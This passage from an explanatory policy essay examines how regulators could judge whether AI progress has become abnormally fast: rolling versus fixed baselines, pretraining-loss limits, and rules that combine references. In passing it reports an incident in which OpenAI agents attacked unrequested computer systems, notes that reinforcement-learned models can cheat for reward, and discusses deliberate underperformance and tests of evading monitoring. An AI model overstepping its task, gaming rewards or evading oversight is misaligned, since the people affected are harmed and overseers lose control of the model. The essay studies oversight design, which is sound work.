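Some imprecision is tolerable because these consequences are modest. If Anthropic declares the threshold met a few months early, it does some monitoring that it would soon have needed anyway. The same measurement would be a much weaker basis for a law that made a company stop its research when progress reached twice the normal pace.

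On AECI, ratios of 1.9 and 2 differ by about 1.5 points a year. That is slightly less than the gap between the paired models that dprkay took to be versions of one another, and far less than the 8-point interval around Mythos 5's score. If METR's 95% interval is treated as a probability distribution around 1.9, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. This estimate does not account for the choice of baseline, the missing jump or the other developers' models.

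Waiting for more data would not help soon enough. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, the models' scores are typically 2 points off the trend, and everyone agrees on the earlier pace. Distinguishing a ratio of 1.9 from one of 2 would then take about eleven models at the new pace, or two and a half years of releases. The pace would also have to stay constant throughout, and METR and Anthropic expect it to change.

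The verdict therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that the pace has at least doubled, the whole interval has to be above two. With an interval proportionally as wide as METR's, the estimate would have to be at least about 2.5. If the company must show that the pace has not doubled, the whole interval has to be below two, and the estimate could be no higher than about 1.4. METR's estimate of 1.9 falls between these limits, so Anthropic could continue under the first rule but would have to stop under the second.

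## Whether a rising baseline makes faster progress acceptable

METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period that ended in October 2025. If a regulator instead always used the previous twelve months as the baseline, then by the end of October 2026 the whole baseline would fall after the speed-up, and 29 points a year on AECI would count as normal. An alarm set at twice the normal pace would then go off only at 58 points a year, nearly four times Anthropic's earlier pace.

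A rolling baseline might therefore end up approving the acceleration that the rule was meant to catch. This is the legitimization argument, and it runs as follows:

1. The regulator compares new progress with recent progress.
2. Recent progress already includes gains that AI helped to produce.
3. The regulator accepts any progress that matches the reference.
4. Any acceleration therefore passes if it is gradual enough.

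### How a gradual acceleration passes

Suppose a developer's models improve by 15 points on a capability index in one year, and the pace then rises by 50% every year. The alarm sounds when the pace is at least twice the baseline.

| Year | Pace, points a year | Compared with the previous year | Compared with the original pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
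| 2 | 33.8 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 3 | 50.6 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 4 | 75.9 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| 5 | 113.9 | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |

If the baseline is the previous year's progress, the alarm never sounds, even though after five years the pace is 7.6 times the original and the developer has gained 297 points, or almost 20 years of progress at the original pace. The alarm sounds in the second year if the baseline stays at 15 points a year.

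A longer rolling baseline catches more. If the baseline is the average pace of the last w years, and the pace rises by a fraction g every year, the ratio between the new pace and the baseline settles at:

ratio = w / (x + x² + … + x^w), where x = 1 / (1 + g)

With a three-year baseline and a 50% yearly rise, the ratio settles at 2.1. If the pace was steady before the rise began, the alarm sounds in the third year. But every rolling baseline has some rate of acceleration that it never catches:

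| Rolling baseline | Fastest yearly rise that never sets off the alarm | Pace after five such years |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year | Just under 100% | 32 times the original |
| Last two years | Just under 62% | 11 times |
| Last three years | Just under 45% | 6 times |
| Last five years | Just under 29% | 3.5 times |

Shorter comparison periods are much worse. If the regulator compares each quarter with the one before, the pace can rise almost sixteenfold in a year without triggering an alarm.

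No developer is known to have accelerated this steadily. The public frontier sped up once, in 2024, and has kept roughly the same pace since. A rolling baseline handles a single sudden doubling of pace better. The alarm sounds, but it stops after a year, when the faster pace has become the baseline. Acceleration may also become too fast for yearly comparisons to matter. Cotra warned that if Anthropic's acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year.

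A rule triggered by one decisive event can also miss gradual change. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and objected that the company's argument overlooked a substantial acceleration of research before AI fully automated it. Such an acceleration could increase the danger even if no model ever replaced the whole research staff.

### Do regulators compare new progress with recent progress?

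Few written rules openly use a rolling baseline. OpenAI's 2024 baseline is fixed, and so is Anthropic's pre-AI baseline, as long as the company doesn't change the date at which it says AI began to matter. Google DeepMind's "historical rates" could be either fixed or rolling.

If a regulator uses the previous model or the industry frontier as the reference, the baseline moves with each new release, even if the regulator never chose a rolling baseline.

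A fixed baseline can also become a rolling one if the company keeps updating it. OpenAI chose 2024, the latest full year at the time. If it revised its framework every year and always used the latest full year, the baseline would be fixed within each edition but would move from one edition to the next. The first premise is therefore false for most of these policies as written, but a few routine revisions could make it true.

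### Does recent progress already include AI's help?

Whether a rising baseline makes faster progress acceptable depends on how recent the progress is. Epoch AI linked the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, which arrived before coding agents were much help. A baseline that ends before late 2025 therefore includes little progress that AI produced.

The evidence for 2026 is much stronger, since METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration by October to AI. In an earlier survey (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027.

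The respondents' answers look like a slowdown against a one-year rolling baseline. They said the value of their work rose by 54% in the year to March 2026, and they expected it to rise by only 25% in the next. Yet the total contribution from AI would be larger than ever. METR saw reasons to doubt the size of the reported values, but the pattern would be the same if everyone had overstated the value by the same proportion.

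Anthropic's code output shows a similar effect. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. If all of that growth had come at a constant rate over the six quarters after 2024, each quarter would have been only 41% above the last, and a regulator comparing successive quarters would never have seen output double.

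More code does not mean proportionally more research, but Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation's assumptions and conclusion.

The second premise is therefore probably true for a baseline that includes most of 2026, uncertain for one that includes only late 2025, and mostly false for earlier ones. A regulator can make it false by ending the baseline early enough.

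### Is matching the baseline the same as being acceptable?

A defender of rolling baselines could reply that a baseline describes what is normal without implying that it is acceptable. A forecaster who calls a hot July normal for the 2020s isn't endorsing global warming, and an analyst can likewise call a model on-trend without claiming that the trend is safe.

This reply is correct about measurement, but a ban that applies only to abnormal jumps gives the measurement legal force. If the ban begins at twice the normal pace, a developer moving at 1.9 times the normal pace may continue, whatever the analyst thinks of the trend. Raising the baseline from 15 to 30 points a year raises the legal limit from 30 to 60, even if the people who updated the baseline only wanted to describe progress more accurately.

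A model that falls below the limit may still be unacceptable for other reasons. If the law also restricts models that can build weapons or break into computer systems, a model exactly on trend can fail those tests. The third premise therefore holds only when pace is the sole test.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, as the 50% example shows. But they are all true only for a rule that has no other test and uses a recent baseline that includes years in which AI did much of the research. Anyone drafting a rule can avoid that combination.

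### Shifting baselines in fisheries

The best-known account of a drifting standard is what the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly called the "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and does the same. As a result, species can gradually disappear without anyone recording the full loss, and targets for rebuilding the stocks are too low.

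Pauly wanted scientists to make more use of old accounts, including anecdotes. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. There was no market for tuna there at the time.

People who assess AI could have a similar blind spot. Someone who started in 2025 has seen only the pace of progress since reasoning models appeared, and may consider it normal. In AI, this shift in baseline can happen within a few years, before a new generation of scientists replaces the old one.

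The comparison with fisheries fails in two ways. First, Pauly's problem was partly that nobody had measured the early fish stocks, whereas AI developers and evaluators have recorded years of scores and can retest many old models. Regulators can easily look up the old pace, so those who use a recent one do so by choice. Second, losing fish stocks is plainly a harm, but a rise in AI capability can be useful, dangerous or both, so forgetting how slow progress used to be causes harm only if the faster pace is a problem.

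### Normalization of deviance at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organization can come to accept a warning sign. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. It had launched at 36°F, although engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping.

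Vaughan expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found instead that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making procedure. Engineers could inspect the O-rings only after a shuttle returned. They repaired whatever had gone wrong, the next shuttle also returned, and NASA gradually came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her as writing that engineers and managers had developed a view of the situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

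This mechanism differs from Pauly's because it doesn't require anyone to forget the original standard. At NASA, each successful flight made the departure from that standard look less serious. AI companies could reason the same way about speed, concluding that because the last acceleration caused no disaster, the next one of the same size should be fine.

Anthropic's testing schedule shows how a company can relax a standard after missing it. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its next policy extended the interval to six months. The company said a tight deadline would lead to rushed, lower-quality tests, which is plausible. Unlike the managers in Vaughan's account, Anthropic published both the lapse and the change, so outsiders could judge its reason.

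NASA's case is a poor analogy for AI progress in other respects. O-ring damage was a fault in a part with a defined job. AI progress has no specified rate, so a faster pace is not a fault in itself. The shuttle also flew repeatedly with much the same design, so a safe return was some evidence that the next flight would be safe. A new AI model can do things its predecessor could not, so the predecessor's safe record is weaker evidence that the new model is safe.

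Vaughan's account is nevertheless a warning against relying on procedure alone. In 2003, foam insulation damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and another crew of seven died when it returned to Earth. Vaughan served on the investigation board, whose report echoed the Challenger findings. According to AHRQ PSNet (2005), a US government resource on patient safety, Vaughan also blamed the scattering of knowledge among secretive groups within the organization. AI companies have a similar problem when they keep evidence about their pace of progress confidential, because fewer people can challenge a decision to treat that pace as normal.

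### Two baselines for the climate

Climate scientists deal with a moving baseline deliberately. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, publishes standards for climate normals, which are 30-year averages. According to WMO, people use normals as a benchmark for current weather and a guide to the conditions a place is likely to have.

These purposes conflict when the climate changes. A farmer choosing crops needs to know what to expect now, while a scientist measuring a century of warming needs a fixed reference. Until 2015, WMO used 30-year periods that didn't overlap, such as 1931–1960 and 1961–1990. Since then it has updated the normal every decade, using the latest 30-year period that ends in a year divisible by 10, but it has kept 1961–1990 for judging long-term change.

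WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) explains that old climate normals could mislead people who manage water, energy or farms. But WMO uses an even older baseline, 1850–1900, to measure progress against the Paris Agreement's temperature targets. The year 2020 was about 1.2°C warmer than that baseline.

The choice of baseline can reverse the apparent direction of a local change. Normal temperatures in the northern plains of the United States fell slightly between the 1981–2010 period and the 1991–2020 period, but the 1991–2020 normals were above the twentieth-century average almost everywhere in the country. Someone who compared only the two most recent sets of normals could conclude that the region was cooling.

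WMO's practice shows that an organization can update one baseline and keep another, if each has its own purpose. A regulator could use recent progress to plan staffing and test schedules, and the pace of an earlier period to decide whether development has become abnormally fast.

Climate normals have advantages that AI baselines lack. Thermometers measured the same quantity in 1961 as they do today, but AI evaluators have to keep replacing saturated benchmarks. WMO also has decades of dense records and gains nothing from a higher normal, whereas a developer that sets its own baseline may gain more freedom from a higher one. Climate normals also describe an average level, and no climate agency uses them to decide how much warming to allow. An AI baseline describes a rate of progress, so the closest climate equivalent would be to treat the last decade's rate of warming as normal and raise an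 alarm only if warming became much faster.

### The case for updating the baseline

The most obvious drawback of a frozen baseline is that it goes out of date. If the baseline were the pace of progress in non-reasoning models, an alarm set at twice that pace would have been on for the past two years, mostly because of a training method that people invented. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so comparisons with 2023 are becoming less reliable.

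New benchmarks are a reason to convert the old baseline to a new scale, as evaluators do for a capability index. They don't justify accepting a faster pace of progress. If too few models have taken both the old and new tests for a precise conversion, the regulator can publish the uncertainty in the converted figure.

A new research method is a better reason to change the baseline, but only if AI did not cause the improvement. Reasoning training met that condition in 2024, but Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 would not if METR is roughly right to attribute it to AI. Updating the baseline automatically would raise it in both cases.

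Another problem is that an alarm that never stops gives no new information. In the 50% example, the fixed-baseline alarm sounds in year two and stays on from then on. Officials may learn to ignore it and could then miss a much larger acceleration.

A regulator can avoid this by setting several thresholds against the same fixed baseline. With thresholds at two, four and eight times the original pace, new alarms would sound in years two, four and six. The regulator could attach a stronger duty to each higher threshold. Some duties should also last as long as the alarm does. If fast research requires close monitoring of AI agents, that monitoring is still needed after a year of fast research.

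The most serious objection to keeping an old baseline is that rapid progress might be safe if developers and regulators can test, monitor and correct models as fast as the models improve. In that case, an old baseline would impose delays without reducing any risk.

A regulator can investigate whether oversight is keeping up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and can intervene in what they do, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight measure bears most directly on the objection. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that goes further and uses no trend. Under it, developers would not cross an agreed limit until their ability to monitor AI reached a milestone.

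A rolling baseline provides none of this evidence. If a safety review takes three months, models improving at 15 points a year gain about 4 points during it. At the fifth-year pace of 114 points a year, they gain 28, so the model reviewed is far out of date by the time the review is finished. To keep the gap at 4 points, reviewers would have to finish in 12 days. They might manage that with AI's help, but a pace only 50% higher than the year before doesn't show that they have. A developer that can show better oversight has a good case for a higher limit, and a regulator can grant one for that reason. But better oversight inside a company doesn't help legislators or workers keep up.

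### Four ways to control the drift

The simplest remedy is for the regulator to freeze the baseline at a period before AI contributed much to AI development. Small accelerations then add up against that baseline, and no developer can raise its own limit by moving faster. The drawback, as already described, is that the baseline becomes outdated.

The regulator can instead publish two baselines, as the WMO does. The rolling baseline shows whether the pace has changed recently, and the fixed baseline shows how far it has moved in total. The rolling baseline remains useful after the fixed one has triggered an alarm. If the pace in the 50% example jumped from 2.25 to 6 times the original in year three, the fixed-baseline alarm would already be on, but the rolling-baseline alarm would sound for the first time. The rule must specify in advance which baseline triggers which duty, because otherwise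 a developer will cite whichever makes its progress look more ordinary.

A cap on cumulative drift lets the baseline move, but only so far:

baseline in use = the smaller of the rolling baseline and m × the original baseline

With m at 1.5, the baseline can rise by at most half, so an alarm set at twice the baseline never requires more than three times the original pace. In the 50% example, the alarm goes off in year three. Once the baseline reaches the cap, it stays fixed, like a frozen baseline set at a higher level. The cap therefore lets the baseline adjust at first, but only delays the point at which it becomes outdated.

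Capping only the baseline's yearly change is weaker. If the baseline can rise by at most 10% a year, the alarm in the example still sounds in year two. But a developer that accelerates by 9% a year never sets it off, and after ten years its pace is about 2.4 times the original.

The last remedy is to freeze the baseline and allow resets only with a public justification. WMO has a similar standard for its fixed period. PreventionWeb describes a proposal to keep 1961–1990 "until there is a compelling scientific case for changing it", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change.

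| Remedy | When the alarm sounds if the pace rises 50% a year | Pace needed to set it off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year only (no remedy) | Never | Twice the previous year's | Misses gradual acceleration |
| Frozen baseline | Year 2 | 2 times the original | Goes out of date |
| Frozen and previous-year baselines together | Year 2 | 2 times the original, or twice the previous year's | The two can disagree |
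| Previous year, capped at 1.5 times the original | Year 3 | At most 3 times the original | Only delays the freeze |
| Frozen baseline, reset after every alarm | Years 2, 4 and 6 | 2 times the last approved baseline | Depends on who approves resets |

A regulator who approved every reset would still have to make three public decisions in six years, whereas a rolling baseline would require none for the same acceleration.

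Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy and provides marked-up comparisons for most of its 2026 revisions, so the changes are easy to find. But a published reason can still be a poor one, and Anthropic's explanation for the July revision did not justify using the fastest past period as the baseline. Outsiders could notice this because the explanation was public, though they had no power to stop the change.

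A rule for resetting the baseline therefore needs someone other than the developer to approve the new one. The developer should have to show what caused the faster pace and that AI was not a substantial cause, or show that oversight has improved enough to make the pace safe. The regulator should decide whether to approve the reset before the next model's scores arrive, and should publish its verdict under both the old and new baselines.

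Two baselines combined with this kind of reset would have handled the 2024 break sensibly. The break would have triggered the alarm, the regulator could have attributed it to reasoning training, and a new fixed baseline could have started from the faster pace. Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 would then have required a separate decision. If METR's estimate of AI's share is right, the company could not have justified a second reset by citing a new human discovery, and would have had to show that its oversight had kept up.

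## Fixed limits and rules that combine several references

A regulator can avoid choosing a baseline by setting a fixed limit on capability. If the limit is 160 on a capability index, a model that scores 161 exceeds it whether the last ten points took a month or ten years. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed fixed limits based partly on how well models predict text.

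### The call to pace the frontier

By then the industry had been debating for months whether to slow down. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Pachocki, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was becoming better at building the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

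Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

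Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and proposed 60 to 90 days for the law. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of self-improvement a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Neither wait limits how much a model can gain in one round. The rule also needs a reference for deciding which models advance the frontier.

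Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought the plan was too weak because making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, made the more basic complaint that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. Four days later, Pachocki suggested something specific to measure.

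### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

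According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model, which began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

Loss is an attractive measure of progress because it keeps falling smoothly after benchmarks saturate. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A developer can also measure it before the later stages of training, and so before anyone uses the model.

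Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wanted developers to compare their losses and agree on shared safety limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. They would then move on to the next limit. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's record would help competitors, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

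A fixed limit might start to matter much sooner if progress speeds up. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. The faster pace would cut the time OpenAI needs to get from 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, from almost three years to less than five months.

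### Kaplan's three objections

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing the company's loss curve. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

His main objection was that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. For example, three Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. The gap is larger for OpenAI's models, according to figures that oaoage cites from Kaplan's article.

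| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss barely changed but the score rose by 22 points, which would have taken almost a year and a half at Anthropic's earlier pace. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss is therefore good evidence about a model's capability only when it is low.

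Kaplan also objected that developers can change the number by adjusting how they train or evaluate a model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could still be highly capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler versions.

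Developers usually want their models to look strong on tests, but a limit gives them a reason to make the models look weak. Loss is especially vulnerable to this manipulation because customers never see it. Customers do notice if the finished model performs badly, so lowering its scores on a capability index is riskier for a company.

Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit on loss would push companies toward smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can sometimes get the reward by cheating.

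### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in loss.

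A limit on loss could therefore at most halve the pace of progress, if the result also applies to the leading companies. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would move researchers and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues thought today's pretrained models might already be good enough that further training could turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still supported the proposal, because a partial standard can gain other limits later.

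Pachocki himself had said that the difficulty of comparing companies was a weakness. Larsen and colleagues thought an outside body could easily solve this by testing every model on the same text. That would standardize the measurement, but models from different companies could still have the same loss and perform differently on practical tasks. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that a model's training data and the way it divides text into tokens determine how its loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on other texts and on practical tasks. Ivanov's results are more encouraging. After a correction for tokens, loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores, and it made little difference whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture of other material.

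### Kaplan's counter-proposal

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan proposed using several measures instead: a capability score for the finished model, such as ECI, tests of whether the model can get around safety monitoring, and an estimate of how far AI has sped up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check the results.

The capability score would register gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses. The evasion tests measure the danger more directly than the score or loss, since a developer that can't monitor a model has a reason to stop regardless of its score. But measuring acceleration requires defining a normal pace, so this part of the proposal again involves choosing a baseline, which a fixed limit avoids.

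### Fixed limits compared with trends

A fixed limit suits dangers that begin at a certain level of ability, such as being able to break into well-defended computer systems. A trend suits harms that arise when capability grows too fast for people to adapt. A developer that improves by a steady 15 points a year from 140 stays on its trend but reaches a limit of 160 after 16 months. Another developer that jumps from 130 to 150 in a month stays under the limit, even though people have had only that month to prepare.

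A fixed limit doesn't rise as progress speeds up, but it can still go out of date. By Ivanov's figures, a limit on loss that allows a model with an ECI score of 150 this year would allow one with a score of 157 next year. Limits on computing power can go out of date too. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, so a limit at that level would have missed them.

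Whether a model exceeds a fixed limit on a capability index can depend on the edition of the index. Claude Mythos Preview's score fell from about 161 to 158.3 between editions of AECI, so it would have exceeded a limit of 160 only in the earlier edition. A limit can also become too strict if developers learn to monitor more capable models, which is why Pachocki tied each limit to a milestone.

The two kinds of rule also give developers different incentives to delay releases. If a model is 6 points above a trend that rises by 15 points a year, its developer can wait about five months and release it on trend. Waiting doesn't help with a fixed limit, since the model's score stays the same. But the company can keep improving its methods while it waits for permission to cross the limit, and Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused progress could leak or lead to very fast growth once the limit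 is gone.

Suppose a limit holds every released model at 160 for a year while research continues to add 15 points a year. When the limit ends, a developer could release a model that scores 175. That model would be on the old trend but 15 points above anything the public had used. A regulator who lifts a limit should therefore restrict the gain over the previous model or raise the limit in small steps.

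### Any reference or all of them

A regulator who uses several references needs to decide what to do when they give different results. For example, allowing for a normal year of progress, the invented release that scored 156 was 5.6 months ahead of expectations based on the developer's previous model, but only 2.4 months ahead of the best rival and less than a month ahead of the trend. Suppose the regulator tolerates three months. The release is then abnormal under an any-of rule, which counts a model as abnormal if it exceeds at least one reference by more than the tolerance. It is normal under an all-of rule, which requires a model to exceed every reference by that much.

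The table shows how the choice of rule affects errors, assuming three independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 70% chance of detecting a real acceleration.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real acceleration | Verdict on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 14% | 97% | Abnormal |
| At least two | 0.7% | 78% | Normal |
| All three | 0.01% | 34% | Normal |

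In practice the rules would differ less, because all three tests use the new model's score. If benchmarks overstate the model's capability, it looks better against every reference. The two-of-three rule is also less of a compromise than it seems, because if the regulator tolerated two months instead of three, the release would also exceed the frontier reference and the verdict would change to abnormal.

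Some errors come from the references themselves, so better measurements would not remove them. An any-of rule that includes the previous model will flag companies that are only catching up. An all-of rule that includes the frontier will miss both a trailing company that has automated its research and a speedup shared by the whole industry.

Anthropic's policy uses an any-of rule for its threshold, which can be met in either of two ways. The policy's July requirement to double both the expected rate and the fastest past rate is an all-of rule, which is harder to meet.

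The same choice arises when a regulator uses several measures of capability. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML, so a rule that required all four to agree would have missed the 2024 break. Loss and ECI disagree even more. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period that includes the 2024 break in ECI (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). In 2026, their loss began falling seven times as fast, while the public frontier on ECI kept advancing at the same pace. A rule that required both measures to speed up would have flagged neither 2024 nor 2026, while a rule that required only one would have flagged both years.

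Whether the 2026 alarm would have been false depends on what caused the jump, since OpenAI may have been catching up on neglected pretraining. An any-of rule is therefore best for deciding when to investigate. A company can easily explain its spending on pretraining, but stopping its research over a false alarm would do it serious harm. The regulator needs stronger evidence for a ban, such as a model exceeding a fixed limit or failing a test of dangerous abilities.

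A trend is also useful alongside a fixed limit, because it shows how soon developers will reach it:

score at which to start a review = limit − current pace × time needed for the review

If the limit is 160, reviews take three months and the frontier rises by 15 points a year, the review has to start when the frontier reaches about 156, almost exactly the score of the invented release. If the pace doubles, it has to start at 152.5. The most recent pace is the right one here because the regulator is predicting when the frontier will reach the limit, not deciding whether the pace is acceptable.

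### Who holds the data and fixes the method

A regulator who chooses between an any-of and an all-of rule after seeing the score of 156 can reach either verdict. The regulator therefore has to publish the rule for combining references, the benchmarks, the edition of the index and the size of each threshold before the developer trains the model. If the rule uses loss, it also has to specify the test text and how to correct for different tokens. Leicht argues that policymakers will turn to a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a better one by the time they want to slow AI down.

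The developer has most of the data these rules need. In September 2026, Anthropic published its own figures for the three measures it had proposed, which cover AI-led research, oversight and computing power. It also described its methods so that other companies could take the same measurements, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). These figures could help a regulator find out why a model is above its trend, which a capability score cannot show. Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify. It is harder to judge whether AI leads a research project or only assists with it, and a company judging its own research has an interest in the answer.

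Anthropic planned to let embedded evaluators monitor the figures, but seven weeks later it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI then published its loss record, even though this hurt its own interests. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and Kaplan's curve appeared four days later. If the law required all developers to publish, each would find it easier to disclose, because it would get its rivals' information in return.

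In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Embedding evaluators in a company only partly addresses this objection if the company decides what they can see and publish. A regulator could instead keep the test text secret, have evaluators run every developer's models on it, and require access to training records so that auditors can look for deliberate underperformance.

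Someone also has to decide when developers may cross a limit. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki did not name anyone to enforce the limits. If each company decided for itself whether it had reached the monitoring milestone, it could lift its own limit, however accurately outsiders measured its models.
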